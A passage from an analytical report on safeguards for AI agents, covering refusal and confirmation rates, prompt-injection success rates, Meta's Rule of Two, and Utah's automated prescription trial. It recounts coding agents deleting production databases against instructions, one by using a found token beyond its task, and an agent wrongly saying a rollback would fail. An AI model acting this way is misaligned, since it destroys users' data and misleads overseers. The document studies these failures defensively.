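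These restrictions differed in strength. The website block and watch mode were built into the system, but OpenAI enforced the ban on banking mainly by training the model to refuse. A trained refusal is more deeply embedded than a written instruction, but both fail whenever the model misjudges the request. On an artificial test set, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have. The confirmations had the same weakness because the model had to recognise when to ask. Over 607 test tasks, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it.

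Confirmations were also OpenAI's main protection against ordinary mistakes. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it found 13 errors. Eight could easily be reversed within minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe (they included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date). OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That estimate is more dependable than one for prompt injection, because nobody is trying to cause the mistakes.

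ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company again trained the model to refuse transfers between financial accounts. The new agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for the most recent version of Operator. An exclusion that depends on training can therefore weaken when the developer changes the model, even if the policy stays the same. A block in the software connecting the agent to a bank would not have changed with the model.

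The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked in 100% of cases that involved completing a financial transaction, but OpenAI does not give the number of trials, so the rule of three cannot be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate at which it fails to ask. OpenAI also imposed some stricter structural limits at launch. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract information from it, and restricted the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets.

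OpenAI has since replaced the product. By September 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directed users to ChatGPT Work, whose browser runs on a remote computer. This browser was at first more restricted than its predecessors. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and tasks that required either would stop.

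By late November, OpenAI had removed both restrictions. Its browser can now sign in to a user's accounts and make payments after the user confirms. The user enters the password in a secure form that hides it from the model, and another model checks the sign-in page for phishing. By default, the browser also asks before visiting a new website. But it stays signed in for later tasks and, unlike in watch mode, can keep working after the user closes the computer.

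OpenAI gives no test results on that page to explain why it lifted the restrictions, and it does not say whether the old refusal to transfer money still applies. Hiding the password protects it from theft, but an attacker who hijacks a signed-in agent does not need it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns businesses that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

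### Financial sites and the Chrome extension

In August 2025, Anthropic began piloting an extension that lets its Claude models operate the Chrome browser. Anthropic blocked categories of websites, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users controlled which other sites Claude could visit. They could also choose an autonomous mode that let Claude act without their approval, though Anthropic did not recommend it.

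A site block does not depend on the model recognising a dangerous request. However, it covers only the sites on its list, and Anthropic acknowledges in its help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that the list probably misses some. Blocking banks also does not prevent purchases from an online shop that has stored the user's card. Anthropic therefore requires confirmation for certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

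By November 2026, Anthropic had relaxed the most relevant exclusion, the block on financial sites, and Claude now asks permission before opening one. Anthropic still blocks adult and pirated content. It also still prohibits stock trading and investment transactions, but does not say on the page what enforces the ban. It strongly advises users against managing financial accounts with the extension and tells them that they remain responsible for what Claude does in their browser.

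The default level of supervision has also changed. When the extension runs as part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating office work, it starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". One classifier, a model trained to spot a particular kind of content, looks for injections in the material Claude reads, and another checks each action before it runs. Users see an approval request only when something looks risky, but they can switch to approving every action themselves.

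Anthropic sets a much stricter default for organisations that handle American health records. The extension is off until an administrator enables it, and even then Claude cannot open any site until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the default. This limits what Claude can reach, and nobody has to predict which sites are dangerous, although an allowed site can still display text from strangers. The stricter default is also much less convenient, which is probably why Anthropic does not impose it on everyone.

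### What the attack rates measure

Both companies have measured how often attacks succeed, but under quite different conditions. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that ChatGPT agent resisted, so the table shows 100% minus each of those figures.

| Agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions | 23%, down from 62% without safeguards |
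| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | 123 test cases in autonomous mode | 11.2%, down from 23.6% without the new safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Artificial web pages with irrelevant instructions or attempts to extract data, read in a text browser | 0.5% |
| | Irrelevant instructions found by human testers, in a visual browser | 5% |
| | Attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 22% |
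| | Attempts to make the agent fetch private data and reveal it | 33% |
| Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8, by November 2026 | Internal test combining attack techniques known to work | Under 0.08% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the products. The Operator test consisted entirely of attacks that had once worked, and when OpenAI reviewed the ones that still succeeded by hand, it judged only one truly concerning, and its monitor caught that one. The ChatGPT agent results cover the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it, so the complete product may have done better. The results also depend heavily on the type of attack. ChatGPT agent resisted 99.5% of the artificial examples but failed a third of the time when an attacker tried to make it fetch private data.

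Anthropic's most recent figure is far lower than its August 2025 figure, but the company changed the test as well as the product. After the pilot, it began reporting results against an attacker that adapts by trying and combining many techniques. This test is harder than a fixed list of cases, which makes the improvement more impressive. However, the attacker still uses techniques that Anthropic knows, and the company warns that its evaluations may not cover new attacks.

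The programmer Simon Willison called the earlier 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be a good idea to let such an agent act alone without completely reliable protection. By that standard, 0.08% is also too high. The standard seems too strict for an agent that can only look up train times, because a successful attack would do little damage. It is easier to defend for an agent that can read and forward a person's email, because even a small rate lets some attacks succeed over many attempts.

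Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time and that a product's users visit 10,000 hostile pages between them. The expected number of successful attacks is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. A user who encounters 70 hostile pages has about an even chance of at least one successful attack. At a success rate of 0.08%, the 10,000 pages would still produce about eight successful attacks on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000.

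A popular product's users could together encounter 10,000 hostile pages, even though that would be a lot for one person. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, a million users would reach that total by visiting 100 pages each.

The independence assumption also makes the estimate too optimistic. An average of 1% could mean that every attack works once in a hundred attempts, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker who found that attack could put it on all 10,000 pages and succeed every time. Every user runs the same model, so one weakness exposes them all. The estimate of 100 successes is based on an average over the attacks in the test, and real use could produce more.

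### Lockdown Mode

*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an optional setting that removes or restricts functions for users whom an attack could harm most, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI offered it to organisations first. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI disables some features entirely where it cannot provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety".

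This is close to a rule for risks that nobody can bound, because OpenAI removes a function for lack of a guarantee and doesn't first have to show that the function is likely to fail. By December 2026, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* listed agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, among the disabled functions. These limits, all of them structural, also stop ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and stop code it has written in Canvas, its editing workspace, from using the network.

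Lockdown Mode blocks injected instructions from sending private data out of the conversation. It does not stop them from reaching the model, so hostile instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file may still lead the model to give a false answer. The setting is therefore a poor defence for someone whose main worry is bad advice, although it protects confidential documents well.

The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workplaces with managed accounts, it does not automatically disable every connected app, so administrators must choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them against allowing apps they do not trust. Even in trusted apps, it advises against allowing actions that write data unless they can confirm that an attacker cannot see the result.

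OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts in June 2026 and does not appear to have weakened its main restrictions since. OpenAI's June help page already listed the same limits on images, deep research, agent mode, Canvas and downloads as in December. But users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. Someone who does so to finish an urgent task loses the protection for that chat, which may be the one where they need it.

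OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people, who can keep using the riskier functions. Some of these functions carry an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI will remove once it decides that security has improved enough, though it gives no figure for how much improvement that requires. Leaving the choice to users makes sense insofar as they know how sensitive their data is, but few can judge how likely an attack is to work.

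### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed a test that developers can apply without estimating any probability. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, meaning alter something such as a file or a booking, or communicate externally.

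An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A new session starts without the text the model read before. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and it credits Willison's "lethal trifecta" as one of its sources.

An attacker can steal data from an email assistant, for example, only if the assistant has all three properties. It must read the attacker's message, have access to the private inbox and be able to send something out. Removing any one property prevents the theft, and Meta gives an example of an agent for each pair of properties that remains.

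A travel assistant reads untrusted web pages when it searches for destinations, and it has access to the user's private details. To limit its outward actions, the developer requires the user's confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit, and lets it open only links from trusted sources. A hostile hotel page could still distort its recommendations, but could not make it book a room without that confirmation.

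A research assistant reads untrusted input and can take external actions, such as visiting any site it needs and filling in forms. The developer therefore runs its browser in isolation, without the user's logins, and limits the private information it receives. An attacker who took control could make it submit nonsense to a website but would find little to steal beyond the user's original request.

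An internal coding agent has sensitive access and can change a company's live systems with little human intervention, so the developer filters what it reads according to who wrote it. Employees review material that the filter has blocked by mistake. Of the three examples, this agent could do the most damage, and its protection against injection depends on keeping strangers' text out.

Meta also allows an agent to move from one pair to another during a session. For example, an agent could research a problem on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it had picked up would remain in its context, but the agent could no longer send the company's data out.

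The accounts agent from the start of this report would have all three properties if it read suppliers' invoices, saw their records and changed their bank details. The company could let it propose changes for a clerk to make, or let it make changes using only details that employees had already verified. Either would satisfy the rule, although the second relies on no unverified invoice reaching the agent.

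### Objections to the rule

The rule can sound more protective than it is. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels the overlap between any two properties "Safe". In its text, Meta claims only that following the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and it lists mistakes, excessive privileges and false information among the problems that remain. The text is easier to defend than the diagram, because a research assistant without access to private data can still send spam.

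Human approval raises a more serious problem. Meta counts the travel assistant as having only two of the three properties, but it can book and pay once the user agrees, so in practice it has all three and an approval gate. The security company Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly and recommends additional safeguards. The strength of the objection depends on how carefully people review requests. A stricter version of the rule would count a property as absent only when a structural limit removes it. The travel assistant would then have to leave the booking to the user, which is safer but makes the assistant much less useful.

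Others will find even the current rule too restrictive. A useful personal agent reads incoming messages, knows its owner's affairs and acts on that information. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks where approvals would be disruptive or ineffective, and hopes that other AI agents can eventually provide the supervision. Claude in Chrome's automatic mode already works somewhat like this. It can read untrusted pages and act on sites where the user is logged in, while classifiers decide what needs approval. It is hard to say whether those classifiers are "reliable", because Meta sets no threshold. They also risk a common-cause failure with the agent, since both are models reading the same hostile text.

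Another problem is that the rule treats each property as either present or absent, so ordering a £5 book and changing a supplier's bank details both count as changing state. Asking what an attacker could do with the tool, as the NCSC does, separates these cases much better and also takes into account the value of a cap on payments. The rule's crudeness has an advantage, because a developer can check for three properties during design but cannot test for attacks that nobody has invented. The security blog mbgsec welcomed this kind of hard boundary and the rule's open statement that prompt injection remains unsolved.

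The rule also does not cover accidental damage by an agent. The internal coding agent satisfies the rule if it reads only trusted material, yet it can still change live systems with little supervision. It could delete a company's production database even without an attacker.

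## Coding agents that deleted production databases

A production database holds the live records that a business and its customers depend on. Engineers normally try out changes first in a development environment, where they write the software, or a staging environment, which imitates the live system. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live data, and in April 2026 another agent deleted the live data of a small company called PocketOS. Amazon's coding tool Kiro reportedly deleted part of a live system in December 2025. No attacker was involved in any of these incidents. Most of the evidence comes from the people and companies affected, who had reasons to blame one another.

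### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. On 18 July 2025, he posted that it had deleted his entire database anyway. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

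Both instructions existed only as text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". By his description, the fault was in the permissions, which let an agent working on unfinished software write to the database behind the finished product. Lemkin's instructions did not remove that access.

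The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while the software engineer Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback and got everything back. Neither source states how long the recovery took. The agent's advice on recovery was unreliable, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned data that he could still recover.

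Masad offered a refund and announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation matters most because, if it works, an agent that ignores a freeze damages only a development copy. Rollback helps after the damage is done, but it can also discard good work because, according to Replit's description quoted in The Stack, it covers the user's edits as well as the agent's.

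### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held PocketOS's database at the hosting company Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

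The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, and searched for an access token, a digital key that lets a program issue commands. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume in nine seconds, with one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service.

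Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession but, given IMDA's warning about agents' stated reasoning, the text is better evidence of the agent's rules than of why it acted. The agent quoted one rule against guessing and another against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover it. Any list of forbidden commands has this problem, because the agent may find a destructive command that the list omits.

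Crane says he did not know that a token for managing domains could delete live data. He also says that every Railway token in effect gave full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

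Narrower tokens would have helped only in part. Abdelwahab describes tokens that can limit a program to a single project or environment, and one limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed to change the domains of a live service, which required access to production. Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict a token by type of action, except through a login system meant for outside apps, so a token limited to production might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

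The deletion also removed the backups that Railway kept with the volume. By February 2026, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars.

Railway kept further copies offsite in case of hardware failure or a disaster at a data centre. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. PocketOS had been without its data for about two days.

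A company could not have counted on Railway's offsite copies as an impact cap, even though they saved PocketOS. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported on Railway's support forum deleting the wrong volume with the same API command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not offer an offsite copy. Railway's 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through its web dashboard.

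Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. That claim is too strong, because Cursor's agent bypassed the safer routes with a token it had found, and a better set of tools would not have stopped it while it could still access that token.

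### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The evidence about Kiro is thinner. On 20 February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the tool had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Neither the newspaper's sources nor Amazon describes any loss of customers' data or says what instructions the engineers gave Kiro.

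Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the event brief but does not give a duration. It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise.

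Amazon has a good argument that the outage could have happened with any tool or by hand, because an engineer who typed the same commands under the same role would also have caused it. Correcting the role would have protected against both. But while the role made the deletion possible, it doesn't explain why Kiro chose it. The newspaper's sources add that AWS gave its AI tools the operator's permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

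The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can make a bad choice and badly set permissions can let it act on that choice. It is still disputed whether a person would have been less likely to make the same choice. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no error rates that outsiders could compare. The disagreement matters less for deciding what an agent may do than the headlines suggested, because Amazon's own diagnosis points to a missing structural limit. Amazon has since required peer review for production access and trained its staff.

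The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

Another dispute followed in March, after four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports Amazon's position that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By that account, the agent did not need access to the live system to contribute to the failure. Withholding credentials prevents an agent from acting directly on a system, but people may still follow its advice.

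Amazon also said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". Limiting how far any single change can spread would remedy this equally well whether the error began with an engineer or an agent.

### Comparing the remedies

The companies' changes, together with those that Crane called for, fall into all three kinds of protection: exclusions, approval gates and impact caps.

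| Remedy | Kind | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Exclusion from live data | The agent obtains a credential that reaches both |
| Withhold or narrow credentials | Exclusion | A forgotten token remains in a file, or a narrow token still permits deletion |
| Peer review before production access | Approval gate | The reviewer misses the error, or approves access without seeing the later commands |
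| Delayed deletion | Impact cap on lost records | Nobody notices in time, or the agent destroys data by another route |
| Independent backups | Impact cap on lost records | The copies are old, incomplete or within the agent's reach |

Separating development and production databases is the strongest answer to the Replit incident, but PocketOS already had a separate staging environment. Its agent reached production because the token worked in both environments. The two exclusions therefore depend on each other, and a company that separates its databases should also search its files for keys that work across environments.

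A more capable model is not an adequate substitute for withholding high-risk actions or adding controls. Crane stresses that he was using Anthropic's flagship model at the time and had written explicit safety rules. Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which the developer could only partly restore from backups. Newer models can therefore still confuse the two environments, though these cases do not show how often such errors happen, since nobody counts the tasks that went well.

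Replit's planning-only mode has the same weakness as the code freeze unless a structural limit enforces it, and even software enforcement can fail. Crane reports that a Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its planning mode, after an agent had deleted files against a user's orders.

Peer review is harder to judge, because Amazon requires it for "production access" but does not say whether a colleague must see each command. If the colleague approves only the engineer's access, an agent using that access could still delete an environment. Requiring approval for each destructive command would be stricter and slower. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion through a separate channel like text message. The separate channel is much better, because an agent that can send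 a deletion command can probably also type a name.

Backups work differently, because they accept that the deletion may happen and limit what it costs. Suppose a rental business takes 200 bookings a day. With a backup from 90 days ago, a deletion could destroy

200 × 90 = 18,000 bookings

With a successful backup every night, the most it could lose is about 200. That limit holds only if the agent cannot delete the backups. PocketOS's volume backups did not meet this condition. In a common-cause failure, one command destroyed the data and made the backups unavailable to the customer.

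Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide now advises customers to export database copies on a schedule and store them outside the project. It says these offsite copies are the only backups it covers that survive the deletion of a project or volume. It also recommends a restore drill, in which customers load a copy into a scratch database, check the contents, and record the copy's age and how long the restore took. The copy's age limits how many records can be lost, and the restore time shows how long recovery should take once someone starts it.

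### A deletion held for 72 hours

Dayos, the company with the three-tier help desk, treated reversibility as a property of each type of ticket. Railway's change shows that a system's owner can make an action reversible. Deletions through the API became recoverable without any improvement to the agent or the data.

Delaying permanent deletion predates coding agents. NetApp's data-storage systems keep a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. A company that withheld deletion from agents because nobody could undo it may be able to allow it once the system keeps deleted data for long enough.

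Suppose the rental business uses a host that holds every deleted volume for 72 hours, and its agent mistakenly deletes the live database at 17:00 on a Friday. The host takes the volume out of use immediately but keeps its contents until 17:00 on Monday. If someone cancels the deletion by then, every booking in the database comes back, including those made on Friday afternoon. The hold recovers more records than a nightly backup, which would miss Friday's bookings.

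This protection lasts only as long as the hold, so the hold has to be longer than the time people take to notice a loss and act on it. If Monday is a public holiday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Tuesday, 88 hours have passed, and the data disappeared 16 hours earlier when the three-day hold ended. A 48-hour hold would have expired on Sunday, before an ordinary working week began. The time needed also varies from one set of data to another. Someone would probably notice a missing live database within minutes, because customers would complain, but a three-day hold would do little for an archive that the accountants open once a quarter.

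Whoever notices a deletion must also know how to cancel it. A reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains that under Railway's hold, the volume stays frozen until an administrator follows a restoration link sent by email. The deletion can remain scheduled even after a customer is using the data again. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, the customer egartei5 had reattached a volume and brought a website back online, but still needed to cancel the volume's scheduled deletion.

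The hold does not limit downtime. The rental business cannot take bookings from 17:00 on Friday until someone restores the volume. If each hour of downtime costs £500 and the restoration takes 12 hours, the business loses £6,000 even though every record survives. It would lose money again if the agent repeated the mistake the following week.

Alternatively, the host could leave the database running for 72 hours and delete it only at the end, so a cancelled request would cause no downtime. But with no outage to reveal the mistake, a business that missed the warning email would learn of the deletion only after the data was gone. The host could instead leave the database running for a day after the warning, then take it out of use and hold it for another 72 hours. An ignored warning would then lead to an outage while the data was still recoverable.

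Neither design helps with data that has already left the system, so actions that send data out need their own limits. If an agent sends customers' driving-licence details to an outsider and then deletes them, restoring the database does not retrieve the outsider's copy. The hold can also make exposure slightly worse when the deletion was justified. For example, if an agent correctly deletes a file of leaked passwords, the file stays in storage for another three days.

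A hold also covers only the actions that pass through it. In May 2026, after Railway's change, a customer reported accidentally replacing a live volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the volume had been wiped instead. An agent allowed to wipe volumes could therefore still take an irreversible action. The hold also doesn't cover deleting rows inside a running database, because that leaves the volume in place. To recover from row deletions, Railway's guide recommends a separate feature that records each change and can recreate the database as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks.

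The agent must not be able to switch the protection off. AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* describes a similar service that retains deleted volumes under rules the customer sets. Customers can use certain tags to exempt resources, such as those holding disposable data. But an agent allowed to add those tags could exempt a live volume and then delete it permanently.

Delayed deletion also causes everyday problems. A user in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* could not reinstall a service because the volume awaiting deletion still counted against a storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another Railway customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the commands had failed and kept repeating them. An agent might draw the same conclusion and then try a more destructive command, so the system should report that the deletion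 has succeeded and that the data will remain for 72 hours.

The rental business could split deletion into two action classes. It could let the agent request held deletions but bar it from wiping volumes, purging held data or changing the hold. The agent could then delete an old test database without approval, because no customer would notice if it were missing for a few hours. For the live bookings database, the business should still require a person's approval or bar the agent from deleting it, because the rental desks would have to close until the held data was restored.

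## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI agent can renew some prescriptions without a doctor deciding each one. Nobody can take back a tablet once a patient has swallowed it, whereas a hosting company can restore a database that an agent deleted by mistake. The state announced the trial in January 2026. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a health-technology company. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The trial was apparently still in that phase in October, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

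The later phases would normally be illegal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. This arrangement, called a regulatory sandbox, lets a state gather evidence about a product before deciding whether to change the law for everyone. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

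The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of the trial. Although it is titled a draft, the Office and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. It had a 12-month term that could be extended once by up to a year, and either party could end it at any time for any reason.

### What Doctronic may renew

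The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment. It may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs listed in the agreement, a number that news reports usually round to 190.

When the trial launched, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* listed the exclusions as pain-management drugs, medicines for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injectables. "Pain-management drugs" is too broad, because ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib are on the permitted list. The agreement excludes controlled substances, which include narcotics and stimulants according to Doctronic's *Prescription refills*.

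The trial excludes controlled substances because they can be abused. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, limits the trial to drugs with "low abuse potential". Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions the concern that patients struggling with addiction could manipulate the system. Checking a patient's identity would not prevent this, because the person giving false answers would be the real patient.

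In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said injectables were excluded "for safety's sake" but named no particular hazard. He hopes to add some diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs once the system has proved safe.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) listed two further exclusions, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The agent checks pharmacy dispensing records, which do not reliably include blood tests. The Office does not explain why it excluded antibiotics, but a likely reason is that a new infection needs a new diagnosis. The laboratory exclusion is hard to apply consistently. For example, the diabetes drug metformin is on the permitted list, although the Office notes that kidney tests are relevant to it.

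### The checks on each renewal

A patient first creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification firm. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes patients sharing a selfie and photo ID. Under the agreement, the patient must also photograph the pill bottle or an old prescription label, and the agent matches the name on it to the verified identity. It then checks Surescripts, a service with records of dispensed medicines, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.

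Next, the agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. These answers matter because, as the Office points out, a prescription may still look active in the dispensing record after a doctor has told the patient to stop taking the drug.

The agent must refer a case to a doctor if it is clinically complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside established guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review. When the Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat.

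The agreement then sets out three phases of review:

- A doctor checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy.
- Doctors check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- Doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month from then on.

This differs from the terms the company described at launch. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10% sample. Axios attributes the review by category to Doctronic, so it may be a stricter rule the company set for itself. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the figure as 250 patients, as the agreement does.

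The permitted list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If Doctronic meant those classes, a review by class would require 2,250 checked renewals before the agent could act alone in all nine. The agreement names several measures, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but doesn't set the results required for the next phase to begin.

Doctronic told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. The agreement does not require insurance, but it preserves patients' right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service seemed to undermine that right. When the Office reviewed them in May, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If these terms defeated an injured patient's claim, the insurance would be of little use to that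 patient. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals made under the trial.

Finally, Doctronic must report to the state every month on how many requests the agent accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, users' complaints, and any harm that Doctronic learns about. Limiting the reports to harm the company knows about is a weakness, because a patient who goes to hospital after a bad renewal may never tell the company. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two reports and judged them substantially compliant, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

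### What 250 clean reviews would show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the serious-error rate is

3/250 = 1.2%

That would allow as many as 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Whether this is acceptable depends on how an error would affect the patient. Loratadine, an allergy medicine, is on the permitted list. Most mistaken renewals of it would probably leave someone taking a tablet they no longer need, and few would count as serious. For such a drug, 250 reviews seem a reasonable basis for moving to later checks.

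Apixaban, a blood thinner, is also on the list. If the agent misses signs of bleeding, the patient could die. An upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate is much too high for this drug, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews with no errors. The 90-day maximum supply limits how long one bad renewal can last, but it doesn't limit how severe the harm can be in that time.

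Reviewing by class matters because common drugs could otherwise supply nearly all the evidence. If only ten of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, a clean record would say little about them. With so few cases, it is better to use the exact formula:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 26%. The pooled figure of 1.2% is therefore consistent with an error rate of about one in four for the drugs where errors matter most.

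The drugs within each class must also be similar. Doctronic's cardiovascular class originally included both amlodipine, a common blood-pressure medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. A doctor could review 250 renewals in that class without seeing one for flecainide. It would be safer to group drugs by how much harm a wrong renewal could do and by what the agent needs to check.

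The second phase adds evidence but gives patients less protection. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases had one renewal each and none involved a serious error, the limit would fall to 0.24%. But in the second phase, a doctor may find an error after the patient has started taking the medicine. In the third phase, at least 90% of renewals could go without routine review by a doctor.

### The first five months

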